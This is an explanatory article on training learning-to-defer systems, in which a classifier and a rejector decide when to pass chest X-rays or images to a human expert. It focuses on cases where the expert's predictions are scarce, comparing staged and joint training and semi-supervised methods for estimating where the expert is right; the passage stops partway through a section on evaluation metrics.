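# Training deferral systems when expert predictions are scarce or costly

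## Why training a deferral system needs the expert's predictions

A deferral system consists of a classifier and a rule that decides, for each case, whether the classifier or an expert answers. The expert is usually a person, such as a radiologist or a content moderator, but can also be a larger and more expensive model. Learning to defer means training the classifier and the rule from data so that the combined system makes few errors. It extends an older idea, rejection learning, in which a classifier may decline to answer for a fixed penalty. Learning to defer replaces that penalty with the particular expert's record, which may be excellent on some cases and poor on others.

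Standard training of a deferral system needs the expert's own answer on every training example. Collecting those answers uses expert time up front, even though deferral is meant to save it.

### One hospital, one radiologist

Suppose a hospital wants to use a classifier to check chest X-rays for airspace opacity, a cloudy region in the lung, and to send some of the images to one particular radiologist. Each image x has a ground-truth label y, either opacity or no opacity, which the hospital treats as correct. The expert prediction m is the radiologist's answer for x, and it may differ from y. The classifier h outputs a label h(x), and the rejector r outputs 0 or 1. The hospital uses the classifier's answer if r(x) = 0 and the radiologist's if r(x) = 1.

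Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the error of the whole system as

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=0]\;+\;\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=1]\Big]$$

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the average over cases. This is the deferral loss. It counts the classifier's errors on the images it keeps and the radiologist's errors on the images it passes on. A hospital that also wants to charge for each consultation can add a cost to the second term.

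To minimise this loss, the system should defer when the probability that the radiologist is right on x, P(m = y | x), is at least as high as the probability of the most likely label given x. The radiologist may know the patient's history, which the image does not contain, and so can beat even the best possible image classifier.

Deferring whenever the classifier is unsure requires no expert predictions, and it works for some experts. Mozannar and Sontag tested this rule on CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who was right with one probability on X-rays that showed a support device and with another on the rest. When both probabilities were 0.7, the confidence rule did as well as a rule that also estimated the expert's chance of being right. When the two probabilities differed, the confidence rule did worse, and training the classifier and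 rejector jointly did better than either rule. Expert predictions are therefore worth collecting when an expert is better at some cases than at others, and finding out whether a given radiologist is like that requires some of the radiologist's answers.

### The term that contains the expert's answer

Gradient descent cannot minimise the deferral loss directly, because the loss counts errors and so stays flat under small changes to the network and then jumps, leaving no slope to follow. The usual remedy is to minimise a smooth function, called a surrogate loss, instead.

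Mozannar and Sontag build theirs by treating "defer" as one more class. The network computes a score g for each label and one further score g<sub>⊥</sub> for deferral. A softmax (exponentiate every score, then divide by the sum) turns the scores into positive shares s that add up to 1. The surrogate for one example is

$$L_{CE}=-\log s_y(x)\;-\;\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log s_\perp(x)$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a classifier, and it falls as the share on the true label grows. The second term is present only if the expert was right, and it falls as the deferral share grows. After training, the system defers if the deferral score is at least as high as every label's score. Mozannar and Sontag proved that this loss is consistent, meaning that its minimiser over all possible functions makes the same decisions as the optimal rule above. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying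 Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss as the standard for methods that train classifier and rejector together.

Suppose a half-trained network sees an X-ray that shows an opacity and gives a share of 0.5 to "opacity", 0.2 to "no opacity" and 0.3 to "defer". Let e = 1[m = y], which is 1 if the expert's prediction m matches the true label y and 0 otherwise. The slope of the loss with respect to option k's score is (1 + e)s<sub>k</sub>, where s<sub>k</sub> is the option's share, minus 1 if k is the true label, or minus e if k is deferral. Gradient descent moves each score in the direction opposite to its slope.

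| | Radiologist right (e = 1) | Radiologist wrong (e = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.693 + 1.204 = 1.897 | 0.693 |
| Slope for "opacity" | 0 | −0.5 |
| Slope for "no opacity" | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Slope for "defer" | −0.4 | +0.3 |

The training step raises the deferral score for this image if the radiologist was right and lowers it if the radiologist was wrong. When the radiologist's prediction m is missing, the loss is undefined, and even the direction of the step is unknown.

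Leaving out the second term wherever m is missing does not solve this problem, because the term is also absent when the expert is wrong. Suppose the hospital has m for a random 1% of images. Counting the missing predictions as errors reduces the radiologist's apparent accuracy to a hundredth of its true value. The optimal rule then compares a number no larger than 0.01 with the probability of the most likely label, which is at least 0.5 when there are two labels, so the system never defers. Treating every missing prediction as correct instead makes the radiologist look at least 99% accurate on every image, so the system defers whenever the classifier is not almost certain.

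The remaining crude option is to throw away the images without m, along with their ground-truth labels, which the classifier could have used. Mozannar and Sontag's results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, give a sense of how much accuracy this can lose. Their synthetic expert was perfect on five classes and guessed on the other five. With 2,000 training images, the combined system reached 70.12% accuracy, while a classifier with no expert, trained on the full set of 50,000, reached 90.47%.

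The surrogate loss depends on m only through 1[m = y], so it doesn't matter which wrong answer the radiologist gave. This makes the problem easier, because a substitute for the missing data only has to indicate whether the radiologist was correct on each image.

Later losses also depend on the expert's predictions. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that the 2020 surrogate can give invalid estimates of how often the expert is right. The theoretical estimate is s<sub>⊥</sub>/(1 − s<sub>⊥</sub>), which exceeds 1 when the deferral share s<sub>⊥</sub> is above one half. This happened on 39.4% of the test images in their CIFAR-10 simulation. They replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each option, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, but their loss still contains 1[m = y]. Standard losses for several experts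 have one such term per expert, so every expert must annotate every training sample, as Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*.

### Ground truth without expert predictions

A hospital can easily have the true label y for every image and the expert's prediction m for almost none, because the two come from different sources. Sometimes y comes from a laboratory test. *DeepCOVID-XR*, a system that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays, was trained and validated on 14,788 images labeled with the patients' RT-PCR test results, so nobody had to read an X-ray to produce the labels.

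In other cases y comes from a panel. Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, use chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that three radiologists labelled together, and note that the panel members most likely differ from the radiologist who later works with the model. Pooled labels can also differ from an individual's answers in crowdsourced data. CIFAR10H, a relabelling of the CIFAR-10 test images, holds about fifty crowdworkers' votes per image. The majority vote could serve as a label, but it would not show which images an individual annotator gets wrong. Mozannar and Sontag therefore drew single votes at random to imitate one average annotator, who was right 95.22% of the time.

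Then there is staff turnover. When a new radiologist joins, every y in the archive remains valid, while every m describes a colleague.

Hospitals can also use software to extract labels from written radiology reports, as in the CheXpert training set. But if the radiologist who wrote the reports is also the expert in the deferral system, the expert's prediction m will equal the label y on every image by construction, and the radiologist will appear never to err in the training data.

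Most methods for scarce expert predictions therefore assume that the true label y is known for every training example and only the expert's prediction m is scarce. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption explicitly and uses it to distinguish its problem from ordinary active learning, in which ground-truth labels are costly to obtain.

The assumption that the label y is correct is convenient but not always safe in medicine. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* explains that some findings on a chest X-ray are non-specific and cannot be fully interpreted without clinical information about the patient. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the researcher Shetty called the existing labels of the NIH database "noisy"; the study announced in the release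 supplied new labels adjudicated by radiologists. In a deferral system, a wrong y teaches the classifier a wrong answer. It also sets 1[m = y] to 0 when the radiologist read the image correctly, so the training data records that radiologist as mistaken. Methods that fill in missing expert predictions do not correct wrong labels.

### What complete annotation costs

Hemmer and colleagues provide a convenient pair of numbers. In one of their experiments the training set has 40,000 images, and with real expert predictions on only 120 of them (six for each of 20 classes) their method came within about 1% of the accuracy that complete predictions give. Those images are small photographs of objects and animals. As an illustration, suppose that they were X-rays and that a radiologist needed 30 seconds for each. Then

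- 40,000 images × 30 seconds = 1,200,000 seconds, or about 333 hours;
- 120 images × 30 seconds = 3,600 seconds, or one hour.

At 40 hours a week, the first figure is more than eight weeks in which the radiologist does nothing else.

The 30 seconds are an assumption, and some measured reading times are shorter and others longer. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* reports an average of 14.8 seconds per chest X-ray for 11 radiologists working in daily practice without AI assistance. At that speed, the full set takes about 164 hours. *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* describes a reading competition in which 111 radiologists needed 3,279 seconds for 50 X-rays without assistance, or roughly 66 seconds each. At that speed, the full set takes about 730 hours. The full set takes 333 times as long to read as the small one at any speed.

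Annotation time also grows with the number of experts. At 30 seconds an image, three radiologists who each annotate everything would need about 1,000 hours in total, and a fourth who joins later would add another 333. When the experts are large language models, the burden is computation, and DeSalvo and colleagues similarly object that querying every model on every training example is at odds with the purpose of deferral. Nguyen and colleagues add that a project without the resources for complete annotation may settle for a smaller training set or fewer annotators, and that having fewer annotators makes the labels less diverse and possibly more biased.

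### Tools and comparison lines in the experiments

Methods that work with few expert predictions rely on the plentiful ground truth, often through an embedding, which is a vector of features that a trained network computes from an input. Hemmer and colleagues first train a network to predict y on all images and then keep the features it computes just before its final prediction. Images that are similar in ways that matter for the diagnosis tend to get similar vectors, so a very small model on top of these vectors can learn something about a radiologist from a handful of predictions.

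Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In FixMatch, one of the algorithms that Hemmer and colleagues use, the model predicts a label for a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled image. If the model's confidence passes a threshold, that prediction becomes the training target for a heavily altered copy of the same image. In the deferral setting, an "unlabelled" image still has its true label y and lacks only the expert's prediction m.

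Most of the experiments use synthetic experts because they supply a prediction m for every image at no cost, and the experimenters know exactly where such experts are weak. But their weaknesses usually depend on something already recorded in the data, such as the class of the object or the presence of a support device. A real radiologist's errors may depend on fatigue or be unrelated to anything in the image, so success with a synthetic expert is weaker evidence that a method works than success with a real one. Hemmer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not know beforehand how strongly image features would be associated with expertise for the radiologists in the NIH data.

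Hemmer and colleagues judge a system trained on few expert predictions by comparing its accuracy with three others, including those of the classifier alone and the expert alone. A system that never defers matches the classifier, and one that always defers matches the expert, so a system must beat both to show that combining them improves accuracy. One of the methods that Mozannar and Sontag ran on CIFAR10H reached 95.09%, no better than the 95.22% of the simulated annotator alone. But it classified about four in five images without the annotator, which reduced the annotator's work in a way that comparing accuracies doesn't measure.

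The third line is the complete-prediction ceiling, the accuracy the same system reaches when trained on real expert predictions for all examples. Each training algorithm has its own ceiling, so a weak algorithm can come close to its ceiling and still have low accuracy. Researchers often report results as a percentage of the ceiling, which overstates how much of deferral's benefit a system keeps. Suppose the ceiling is 90% and the better of classifier and expert scores 86% alone. A system at 99% of the ceiling then scores 89.1%, so it keeps 3.1 of the 4 points that deferral could have added, or a little over three quarters.

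## Training the classifier and the deferral rule on different data

The simplest way to handle missing expert predictions is to train the two parts of the system one after the other, each on all the data it can use. The hospital first trains the classifier on every image that has a ground-truth label, without using the radiologist's predictions. Then it freezes the classifier and trains the rejector on the few images the radiologist has read. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, call this staged learning. They compare it with joint learning, which trains the classifier and rejector together and can therefore use only the images the radiologist has read.

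Recent papers use other terms for the same split. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) distinguishes one-stage from two-stage methods, and *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses "post-hoc" for adding a rejector to a fixed classifier. The post-hoc approach also suits a hospital that has bought its classifier and cannot retrain it.

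The first stage can ignore the radiologist because the best possible classifier is the same for every expert. In the optimal classifier-rejector pair, restated in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), the classifier picks the most likely label for each image, and only the rejector depends on the expert's chance of being right. With a flexible enough classifier and unlimited data, staged and joint training produce equally good systems. Joint training tends to work better when the classifier is too simple for the task, and staged training when expert predictions are scarce.

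### How the rejector learns in the second stage

One option is to minimise the deferral loss with the classifier held fixed. If the classifier and the radiologist are both right about an image, or both wrong, the rejector's choice doesn't change the number of errors. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) uses this fact to reduce the second stage, for a single expert, to binary classification on the examples where either the classifier or the expert is right, but not both.

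That can leave very few examples. Suppose the classifier and the radiologist are each right on 90% of images and their errors are independent. Exactly one of them is right on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of images, so 120 readings by the radiologist yield about 22 useful examples. The hospital must also check the classifier on images outside its training set. A network that has memorised its training images makes almost no errors on them, so a rejector trained on those images would learn almost never to defer.

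The other option is to train a separate model to estimate how likely the expert is to be right, and to defer whenever this estimate exceeds the classifier's confidence in its answer. All 120 readings then contribute to the estimate. But the comparison works only if both numbers are accurate probabilities, and an overconfident classifier will keep images that it should pass to the expert. Charusaie and colleagues used this version of staged learning in their experiments, as did Mozannar and Sontag.

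### What staged training loses when the classifier is weak

When a classifier cannot label every image correctly, staged training minimizes the number it gets wrong, regardless of whether the radiologist could have handled those images instead.

An example adapted from a proof by Charusaie and colleagues shows the harm. Suppose that software reduces each X-ray to two measurements, and that there are only four kinds of X-ray, A, B, C and D, which lie in that order around the corners of a square. Only A and C show an opacity. The classifier has to separate the labels with one straight line. A line can be chosen to classify any three corners correctly, but no line classifies all four correctly. The radiologist reads only A correctly.

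| | A (26% of images) | B (25%) | C (25%) | D (24%) | System error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | |
| Staged classifier | right | right | right | wrong | 24% |
| Joint classifier | wrong, but deferred | right | right | right | 0% |

The staged classifier misclassifies D because D is the rarest kind of case. The radiologist misreads D too, so no rejector can correct the error by deferring. The jointly trained classifier misclassifies A instead, and its rejector sends A to the radiologist.

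Charusaie and colleagues turned this into a general bound for tasks with two labels. They measure the flexibility of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane, d is 3. Let H be the family of classifiers and R the family of rejectors. For any given pair of families, some combination of data and expert makes the staged system's error exceed the joint system's by the largest amount. Δ is the smallest that this worst-case excess can be, over all pairs of families with the given VC dimensions. Their Theorem 1 states that

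$$\frac{1}{d(\mathcal H)+1}\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;\frac{d(\mathcal R)}{d(\mathcal H)}$$

For the square, the lower bound is 1/4, and the example approaches it as the four kinds become equally common. With d(H) = 20 and d(R) = 2, the lower bound is 4.8% and the upper bound is 10%. Raising d(H) to 1,000 with the same rejectors lowers them to 0.1% and 0.2%. If the rejector family is as flexible as the classifier family, the upper bound is an uninformative 100%.

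Charusaie and colleagues state the lower bound for every pair of families, provided that the rejector can defer one of two chosen cases and keep the other, but they show the upper bound only for one favourable pair that they construct. A hospital therefore cannot compute d(R)/d(H) for its own network and treat the result as a guarantee, despite their comment that the gap "is no larger than" the ratio. The theorem also describes a worst case and assumes that both methods find their optimum on the true distribution, so it does not account for a shortage of data.

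Mozannar and Sontag simulated a more typical case. They generated 200 random tasks with ten features and two groups of cases, and gave the expert the best possible rule for one of the groups. The classifier and rejector were both linear. On average, joint training beat staged training by 6.39 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.71 to 9.06. A linear classifier on ten features has a VC dimension of 11, so the worst-case loss for this family is at least 8.3%. The average loss in the simulation was not far below that figure.

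The 6.39-point gain depended on a weight α that Mozannar and Sontag had added to their surrogate loss. This weight scales the term for the true label whenever the expert is right. The gain came with α = 0, where the classifier is not trained to fit cases that the expert gets right. With α = 0.5 or α = 1 (the standard surrogate), joint training only matched staged training.

One theoretical explanation is that the surrogate's consistency guarantee applies to its minimiser over all possible functions, so it implies little about a family as narrow as straight lines. The stronger property needed here is realizable consistency: if the chosen families contain a pair with zero error, minimising the surrogate within those families must lead to a pair with almost none. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reports that the common joint surrogates lack this property. So a hospital with a weak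 classifier may collect all the expert predictions that joint training needs, and still miss the better system because it minimised a surrogate that isn't realizable-consistent.

Charusaie and colleagues also varied the classifier's size on CIFAR-10, using Mozannar and Sontag's synthetic expert, which is always correct on half of the classes. They trained convolutional networks of eight sizes, with between one and a hundred filters in each convolutional layer. The lead of joint over staged training shrank as the classifier grew, as the theorem suggests. This supports the theorem only loosely, because the rejector was always as large as the largest classifier. If parameter count is any guide to VC dimension, the upper bound was therefore never below about 100%.

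### What staged training gains from images the expert never read

Charusaie and colleagues then asked what happens when data run short. Let n<sub>l</sub> be the number of images with both a ground-truth label and an expert prediction, and n<sub>u</sub> the number with a ground-truth label only. Their Proposition 1 gives an upper limit on each system's error. Both limits start from the error of the best available system and add penalties for learning from a finite sample. The main penalties are

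$$\text{staged: }\;\mathfrak R_{n_u}(\mathcal H)+2\,\mathfrak R_{n_l}(\mathcal R)\qquad\qquad \text{joint: }\;\mathfrak R_{n_l}(\mathcal H)+2\,\mathfrak R_{n_l}(\mathcal R)$$

𝔑<sub>n</sub>, written as a Gothic R in the formula, is the Rademacher complexity. It measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels on n examples, and it shrinks as n grows. The two lines differ only in the classifier's term, which shrinks at the rate set by the plentiful images in staged training and by the scarce ones in joint training.

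The classifier's term in the error bound can be much smaller under staged training than under joint training. Charusaie and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity of a family with VC dimension d by √(2d ln(en/d)/n), where n is the number of training examples. For a simple classifier family with d = 10 and a hospital with 40,000 images, of which the radiologist has read 120, the classifier's term is at most 0.07 under staged training and 0.76 under joint training. These limits are too loose to forecast error rates, which cannot exceed 1, because the rejector's term alone is 1.5 under either method if the rejector family has the same VC dimension.

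Staged training still needs expert predictions because the rejector's term depends on n<sub>l</sub> under both methods. Charusaie and colleagues note that both need on the order of log(1/ε)/ε² expert-labelled examples to bring the bound within ε of the best system. By that formula, cutting ε from 10% to 5% takes about five times as many expert predictions, however many other images the hospital owns.

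Proposition 1 assumes realizability, meaning that the family H contains the best possible classifier. This rules out the weak classifiers of the previous section. If H contains the best classifier, some rejector combined with it is as good as any pair that joint training could find, so staged training loses nothing. Theorem 1 and Proposition 1 therefore cover opposite situations, and neither settles the case of a hospital with a weak classifier and few expert predictions.

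### Experiments with few expert predictions

To test the data trade-off, Charusaie and colleagues kept CIFAR-10 and the half-perfect expert, and varied the share of training images that had an expert prediction. They repeated each setting ten times with a new random selection of these images. The staged classifier trained on all images, while the joint system trained only on those with expert predictions. A third system first learned to predict the ground-truth label from the images without expert predictions, then trained jointly on the rest.

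Staged training was more accurate than joint training when fewer than about half of the images had expert predictions. This threshold is approximate because Charusaie and colleagues plot the accuracies without listing them. Pre-training helped the joint system, but it was still less accurate than staged training when expert predictions were few. All networks in this test were the largest size from the earlier experiment, the size at which joint training helped least. With a smaller classifier, joint training might have matched staged training with fewer expert predictions.

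The advantage of staged training comes entirely from the additional ground truth, so it disappears when ground truth is as scarce as expert predictions. In Mozannar and Sontag's test with only 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with an expert prediction, the staged system reached 62.33% accuracy, against 70.12% for the joint one. The staged system kept 73% of the test images for its classifier, which was right on only 59% of them, while the joint system kept 36%. Mozannar and Sontag point out that their joint method trains one network and the staged method trains two, which matters when data are scarce.

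Mozannar and Sontag had already tested deferral with limited expert data in 2020, using the relabelled images of CIFAR10H. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images had no expert predictions. They randomly split the 10,000 test images in half ten times, using one half for training with the simulated annotator's predictions and the other for testing. The annotator had therefore labelled 5,000 of the 55,000 training images, or 9%. Its accuracy averaged 95.22% but varied by class, with about 91% on cats and 98% on horses, so a rejector could make some use of these small differences.

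| Training method | System accuracy | Share kept by classifier | Classifier accuracy on kept images | Annotator accuracy on deferred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | 95.09% | 79.48% | 96.09% | 90.94% |
| Joint, after pre-training on ground truth | 96.03% | 60.81% | 98.11% | 92.77% |
| Joint, with estimated annotator errors | 96.29% | 51.67% | 99.2% | 93.18% |

The last row uses artificial expert predictions, which let joint training use all 55,000 images. The middle row is harder to reconcile with the later study. Its system was trained in almost the same way as the pre-trained system of Charusaie and colleagues, which did worse than staged training when expert predictions were few. Here, however, the system in the middle row was 0.94 points ahead with only 9% of the images labelled.

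Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Mozannar and Sontag used a much stronger type of network, and 5,000 predictions may be plenty to learn the habits of an annotator who seldom errs. The staged classifier may also have been overconfident. It kept nearly four fifths of the images, although its accuracy on them was barely higher than the annotator's overall average. If so, the baseline failed at comparing the two confidences, and better calibrated probabilities might have closed part of the gap.

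The pre-trained joint system was more accurate but needed more of the annotator's time. It deferred 39% of the images, almost twice the staged system's 21%, for less than one extra correct answer per hundred images. A hospital that pays for every consultation might reasonably prefer the staged system.

Research from 2025 and 2026 has changed the tools more than the evidence on this trade-off. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) develops surrogate losses for the second stage, with consistency guarantees, so staged training no longer has to rely on comparing confidences. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared the accuracy and deferral of one-stage and two-stage models on familiar and unfamiliar data. Both models deferred the right images at first, but their choices worsened quickly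 at a deferral rate of about 15% for one and 40% for the other. The two-stage model also seemed to have learned an unwanted shortcut for deciding when to defer. These results suggest that a separately trained rejector may be unreliable, but they don't show how many expert predictions each method needs.

### When a weak classifier justifies more expert predictions

Staged training is the sensible starting point for a hospital with a modern image network, 40,000 labelled X-rays and a few hundred readings by the radiologist. If the crossover on CIFAR-10 held for X-rays, the radiologist would need to read about 20,000 images before plain joint training matched staged training, which would take about 167 hours at 30 seconds an image.

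The extra reading can be worthwhile if the classifier has to be simple, for instance because doctors want to inspect a linear model or because the software must run on a small device. Even then, the radiologist has to be especially good at a recognisable group of images, rather than equally good at all of them, so that the classifier doesn't need to be accurate on that group.

A hospital can test whether joint training could help before it pays for more readings. Suppose the readings so far suggest that the radiologist struggles with X-rays that show no support device. The hospital trains a second copy of its classifier on only those X-rays, for which it already has the ground truth, and compares the copy with the original on held-out X-rays of the same kind. If the copy is no better, the original was not losing accuracy on these X-rays, and joint training has little to improve.

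If the copy is clearly better, the hospital may not need joint training either. It can keep the copy as its classifier and send the X-rays with support devices to the radiologist. In the linear simulation, Mozannar and Sontag built such a system for comparison, using full knowledge of the two groups, and joint training came within 0.22 points of it. The case for buying thousands more readings is strongest when the classifier is weak and the radiologist's strengths are not tied to any feature the hospital has recorded, because then the hospital cannot write the deferral rule by hand.

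## Predicting the expert's correctness from a few labelled examples

For their most accurate system on CIFAR10H, Mozannar and Sontag estimated the annotator's errors from 5,000 real answers. In 2023, Hemmer and colleagues published a method that makes this kind of estimate from about a hundred answers, and sometimes from a dozen.

Their method adds another model, the expertise predictor, which estimates whether the expert would be right about a given image. Where a real expert prediction is missing, the method inserts an artificial one that matches this estimate. Joint training, or any other algorithm that needs complete expert predictions, can then use every image that has a ground-truth label. *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams* (Hemmer, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, assumed that every expert had given a prediction for every training image.

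### One photograph without an expert prediction

The larger of the two experiments uses CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 subclasses, such as otter, seal and beaver, which are grouped into 20 superclasses, such as aquatic mammals. The classifier and the expert both have to name the superclass. Suppose the expert has predicted the superclass of 120 of the 40,000 training images, six from each superclass. One of the other 39,880 images shows an otter. Its ground-truth label y is "aquatic mammals", and its expert prediction m is missing.

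Hemmer and colleagues first train the embedding network Φ on the ground truth of all n images, together with a final layer Ω that guesses the superclass, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H\big(y_i,\;\Omega(\Phi(x_i))\big)$$

where H is the cross-entropy between the true label and the guess. The otter's embedding now probably lies near those of seals and beavers. This step involves no expert, so a hospital can do it once and reuse the embedding for every radiologist it hires.

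Next, they reduce each of the expert's 120 answers to e, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The expert could assign the otter to any of 19 wrong superclasses, and an expert who is right 90% of the time makes only about 12 errors in 120 answers. That is too few to show which superclasses the expert mixes up, but it may be enough to show which kinds of image the expert gets wrong. If the expert systematically confuses two particular classes, the reduction discards that information, but Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss would not have used it anyway.

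The expertise predictor is a single layer of weights that takes an embedding and outputs a probability for "correct" and one for "wrong". With the ResNet18 network that Hemmer and colleagues used for X-rays, an embedding has 512 features, so the predictor has 2 × 512 + 2 = 1,026 parameters, while the network beneath it has millions. Even 1,026 parameters are hard to set from a dozen expert answers, so the method also trains the predictor on images the expert has not answered.

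### How unanswered images train the predictor

*FixMatch* (2020) combines pseudo-labelling (training a model on its own predictions) with consistency regularisation (training it to give the same output for altered copies of one image). The weak alteration may be a flip or a small shift, and the strong one may shear the image or distort its colours. *CoMatch*, by Li, Xiong and Hoi (2020), in *CoMatch*, adds a further term. Hemmer and colleagues tried both algorithms, and the full loss is

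$$\underbrace{\frac1l\sum_{i=1}^{l}H\big(e_i,\,p(x_i^{\text{weak}})\big)}_{\text{answered images}}+\lambda_u\underbrace{\frac1u\sum_{j=1}^{u}\mathbf 1[\max q_j\ge\tau]\,H\big(\hat q_j,\,p(x_j^{\text{strong}})\big)}_{\text{unanswered images}}+\lambda_c\underbrace{\frac1u\sum_{j=1}^{u}H\big(\hat W^{q}_j,\,\hat W^{z}_j\big)}_{\text{CoMatch only}}$$

Here l and u are the numbers of answered and unanswered images, p is the expertise predictor's output for an altered image, and the two λs are fixed weights. The term for answered images is the ordinary supervised loss on e.

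The otter image contributes to the term for unanswered images. Suppose the 120 answers include two seals and a beaver, the expert got all three wrong, and the predictor has learned this pattern. For a weakly altered copy of the otter image, its output q is 0.97 for "wrong" and 0.03 for "correct". FixMatch compares the larger number with the threshold τ, originally set to 0.95. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) uses the same value in its extension of the method to many experts. Since 0.97 is above the threshold, "wrong" becomes the otter's pseudo-label, q̂.

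The predictor then processes a strongly altered copy of the otter image and gives "wrong" a probability of only 0.70. The loss for this image is −log 0.70 = 0.357, and its slope with respect to the score for "wrong" is 0.70 − 1 = −0.30, so gradient descent raises that score for the strongly altered copy. If the output for the weakly altered copy had been 0.90, the image would have contributed nothing to this training step.

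The distortion has to be strong for the step to have much effect. With two weakly altered copies, the predictor would give about 0.97 to both, and the slope would be −0.03, a tenth as large. *DoubleMatch* (2022) likewise describes strong alterations suited to the type of data as crucial to FixMatch's gains over earlier methods. FixMatch's strong alterations may suit X-rays less well. Nguyen and colleagues point out that they were designed for natural photographs and can create artefacts in medical images, where researchers often leave out the shearing.

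The method never checks a pseudo-label against the expert. If the expert is good at otters but the pseudo-labels mark them "incorrect", training on those labels reinforces the error. FixMatch works when similar images tend to have the same label. This is usually true when the label is the kind of object in the image, but less obviously true when it is whether a particular person classifies the image correctly. The more common label may also come to dominate the predictions. When an expert is right 90% of the time, most of the images that pass the threshold early in training are likely to be labelled "correct", and training on them pushes the predictor further towards that output.

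CoMatch replaces the hard pseudo-label with a smoothed one that takes the predictions for similar images into account. Its extra loss term compares two graphs of the images. The first, Ŵ<sup>q</sup>, has strong links between images with similar pseudo-labels. The second, Ŵ<sup>z</sup>, has strong links between images whose strongly altered copies have similar low-dimensional embeddings, computed by two additional layers. The loss makes the embedding graph more like the pseudo-label graph, so the embeddings of images with similar pseudo-labels move closer together. Li and colleagues reported that CoMatch beat FixMatch by 12.6 percentage points on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, when 1% of the images had labels.

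### From an estimate to an artificial answer

After training, the expertise predictor outputs "correct" or "wrong" for every unanswered image, whichever is more probable. The method converts this into an artificial expert prediction:

$$\hat m=\begin{cases}y & \text{if the output is ``correct''}\\[2pt] \text{a random label other than } y & \text{if the output is ``wrong''}\end{cases}$$

The predictor outputs "wrong" for the otter, so the method draws one of the other 19 superclasses, perhaps "household furniture". No real expert would make that mistake, but Mozannar and Sontag's loss treats all wrong labels the same. The conversion also discards the predictor's confidence, so probabilities of 51% and 99% lead to the same artificial answer, which can affect later deferral decisions.

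The training set now contains 120 real and 39,880 artificial expert predictions. Hemmer and colleagues trained three deferral algorithms on such mixtures. The first was Mozannar and Sontag's joint method. The second was a staged method by Raghu and colleagues (2019), which compares the classifier's confidence with that of a model of the expert's errors. The third, by Okati, De and Rodriguez (2021), assigns each example to the classifier or the expert according to their losses on it, and trains the classifier only on the examples assigned to it.

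The staged method does not strictly need artificial predictions, because its expertise predictor already models the expert's errors. A hospital could compare that predictor's output directly with the classifier's confidence to decide whether to defer. Joint training cannot skip the artificial predictions in this way.

### Two simulated experts and one radiologist

On CIFAR-100, Hemmer and colleagues used 40,000 images for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They simulated a strong expert, H90, who is always right on 90 of the 100 subclasses, and a weaker one, H60, who is always right on 60. On the remaining subclasses, the expert names a random subclass, favouring those that resemble the true one. Answers are scored only by superclass, so an expert who mistakes an otter for a seal is still correct, and the two experts'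 accuracies are somewhat above 90% and 60%.

The way they chose each expert's strengths probably helped the method. They picked one subclass at random and drew the others with a preference for subclasses similar to it, measuring similarity with features from an EfficientNet-B1 network. The experts' strengths therefore cluster in that feature space, which is probably close to the one the expertise predictor uses, because the method's embedding comes from a network of the same type.

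The clusters matter because 120 answers do not cover all the subclasses. If six images are drawn at random from a superclass of five subclasses, each subclass has a (4/5)<sup>6</sup>, or about 26%, chance of being missed. The predictor has to guess the expert's ability on roughly 26 of the 100 subclasses from similar ones. In their 2022 paper, Hemmer, Schellhammer and colleagues had instead drawn each expert's strengths uniformly from all 100 subclasses. Such an expert would have been a harder test, because the predictor could infer very little about ability on otters from ability on seals.

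The second experiment used a real radiologist and the NIH chest X-rays. Hemmer and colleagues chose the radiologist who had provided the most labels, 2,350, and selected airspace opacity because the images were balanced between those with and without it. They set aside a random 20% of patients for testing, which leaves roughly 1,880 training images. The embedding network had already trained on more than 224,000 X-rays from CheXpert, so the method's ability to learn from few expert predictions depends on having many ground-truth labels from another dataset.

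### How well the predictor finds the simulated experts' errors

Hemmer and colleagues scored the expertise predictor with F<sub>0.5</sub>, which combines precision and recall. They don't spell out which output counts as positive, but they code "correct" as 1, and the scores fit that reading. Precision P is then the share of "correct" outputs for which the expert really is correct. Recall R is the share of the expert's correct answers that the predictor marks as correct. The score is

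$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P+R}$$

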